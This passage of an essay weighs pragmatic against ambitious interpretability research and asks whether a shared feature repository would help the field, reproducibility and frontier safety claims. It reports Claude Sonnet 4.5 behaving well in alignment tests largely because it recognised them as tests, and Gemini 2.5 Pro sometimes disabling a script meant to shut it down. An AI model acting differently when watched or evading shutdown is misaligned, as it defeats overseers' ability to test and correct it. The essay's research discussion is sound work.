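One task on one model is limited evidence, and Smith and colleagues agree that it alone would not have changed their plans. They were more worried that other groups had found similar results for other uses and that clear successes were rare. They decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

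In December 2025 the team went further and gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models. It turned to problems where it could measure progress on a safety-related task. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), team leader Neel Nanda used Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main example.

Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that represented this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Features from sparse autoencoders did not work better than this direction.

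In another of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers examined its written reasoning rather than its internals, concluded that it was confused about which instruction mattered more, and rewrote the prompt to specify that shutdown took priority. After that, it always complied.

All this counts against spending heavily on a repository of labelled sparse autoencoder features, but not against sharing in general. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* welcomes shared infrastructure and data sets once researchers know what is holding them back. It also still rates sparse autoencoders as powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, and a public collection of features can help with that search. The team would probably want a repository that stored tasks, simple baselines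 and results, including failures.

### Replies from people who want fuller understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, replied within days. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that a fix is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works. Someone who fixes a program by trying settings at random can't predict when it will break again.

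Gao also argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. A well-known 2022 circuit for a simple task about names in a sentence contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. OpenAI's newer method explains behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and the result passes a slightly stricter test.

The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because OpenAI trained new models to have simple circuits, while the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. Gao acknowledges this, and also that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests available. One commenter replied that no human could ever keep all the detail of a large model in mind, so full understanding is impossible however good the methods become.

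In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected more broadly that requiring researchers to explain in advance how their theories will be useful might prevent the most important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered that most progress in the world comes from small improvements.

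In 2026, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* continued the dispute by arguing that requiring researchers to beat simple baselines selects for work that beats them, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. It singles out NLAs because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. That is a fair criticism of the method Anthropic used in its September card, although Anthropic gives much the same warning.

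Goodfire's work on neurons is the most ambitious recent attempt at fuller understanding, and the company's *On Optimism for Interpretability* makes a general case for it. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial reason to be hopeful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Chris Potts of Stanford, gives examples of studies that have already improved AI systems. In 2013, for instance, two researchers visualised what an image classifier had learned and used the results to design a better one, without any shared catalogue of features.

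Other researchers are looking for a middle ground between Google DeepMind's position and Gao's. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) sees merit in both. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, proposes judging a study by whether it lets people make concrete decisions outside interpretability research.

A repository doesn't have to settle this disagreement. Neuronpedia already hosts OpenAI's sparse models alongside other kinds of object. Both sides want claims that other people can test but disagree about which tests matter, so an entry should be able to hold several tests. Deciding how to spend the budget is harder, but until sparse autoencoder features do better on practical tasks, it would make sense to spend more on testing a few thousand entries than on labelling millions.

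### Does a repository help people enter the field?

A shared repository probably helps alignment research grow and makes it more trustworthy, though the evidence is mostly indirect. In a 2025 podcast interview with Nanda, Wiblin said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Neuronpedia opened in 2023, so it can't explain the beginning of that growth. Funding, courses and public interest in AI must account for much of the rest.

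But Neuronpedia plausibly helps the field grow. A student can trace a circuit in a browser without renting a server. Lin's post announcing the new tools also announced a two-part video course on attribution graphs and advertised a fellowship with Nanda, many of whose past fellows had no research experience when they started.

A drawback of a shared repository is that beginners will tend to study whatever it makes easy to study. Hundreds more papers on one small model would make the field larger without necessarily making anyone safer. The repository could counteract this by giving beginners a list of claims that need a second test, preferably in a new model. PomBase's curators similarly ask authors for specific help.

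### Does it make findings reproducible?

For open models it does, if the repository keeps the exact files so that anyone can rerun the experiment.

Smith and colleagues describe their study well, but they tested their detectors partly on internal conversations, so outsiders can repeat the comparison only on the public data. A repository's maintainers could ask authors to report results on the public data separately.

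A shared repository could also make a result look more solid than it is. If everyone uses the same stored dictionary, everyone will find the same feature, even if it rarely recurs in other dictionaries. Repeating the result this way doesn't confirm it, so the entry would also need to show how often the feature recurs in other dictionaries.

Barez and colleagues describe a growing demand for interpretability claims that are reproducible and falsifiable. A shared record helps more with reproducibility. To make a claim falsifiable, its author has to state in advance what result would count against it.

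### Does it make safety claims about frontier models credible?

A shared repository mostly wouldn't make alignment research more trustworthy. Testing a feature in Gemma provides no evidence about Claude, and outsiders can't run the experiments needed to check a company's interpretation of its own model. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September system card itself, though it also brought in outside testers.

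A repository could still help by publishing error rates for the methods. If investigators with an NLA find 60% of planted behaviours in open models and raise a false alarm on 20% of the untouched copies (invented figures), readers of a system card would have some idea how much to trust a similar investigation. The rates might not carry over to a much more capable model, especially one that is good at hiding things.

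The repository could also hold dated plans. Before examining a new model, a company would deposit a list of the probes and features it intended to check and the results that would worry it. The system card would cite the plan by its accession number. If the plan was sensitive, the company could deposit a digital fingerprint of it and reveal the text later. Readers would then know that the company had not chosen its tests after seeing which ones gave reassuring results.

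Neither measure replaces outside testers with real access to the model, which only the company or a government can provide. Doing only the easy part could also mislead people, because an accession number in a system card could make a weak claim look official. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability.
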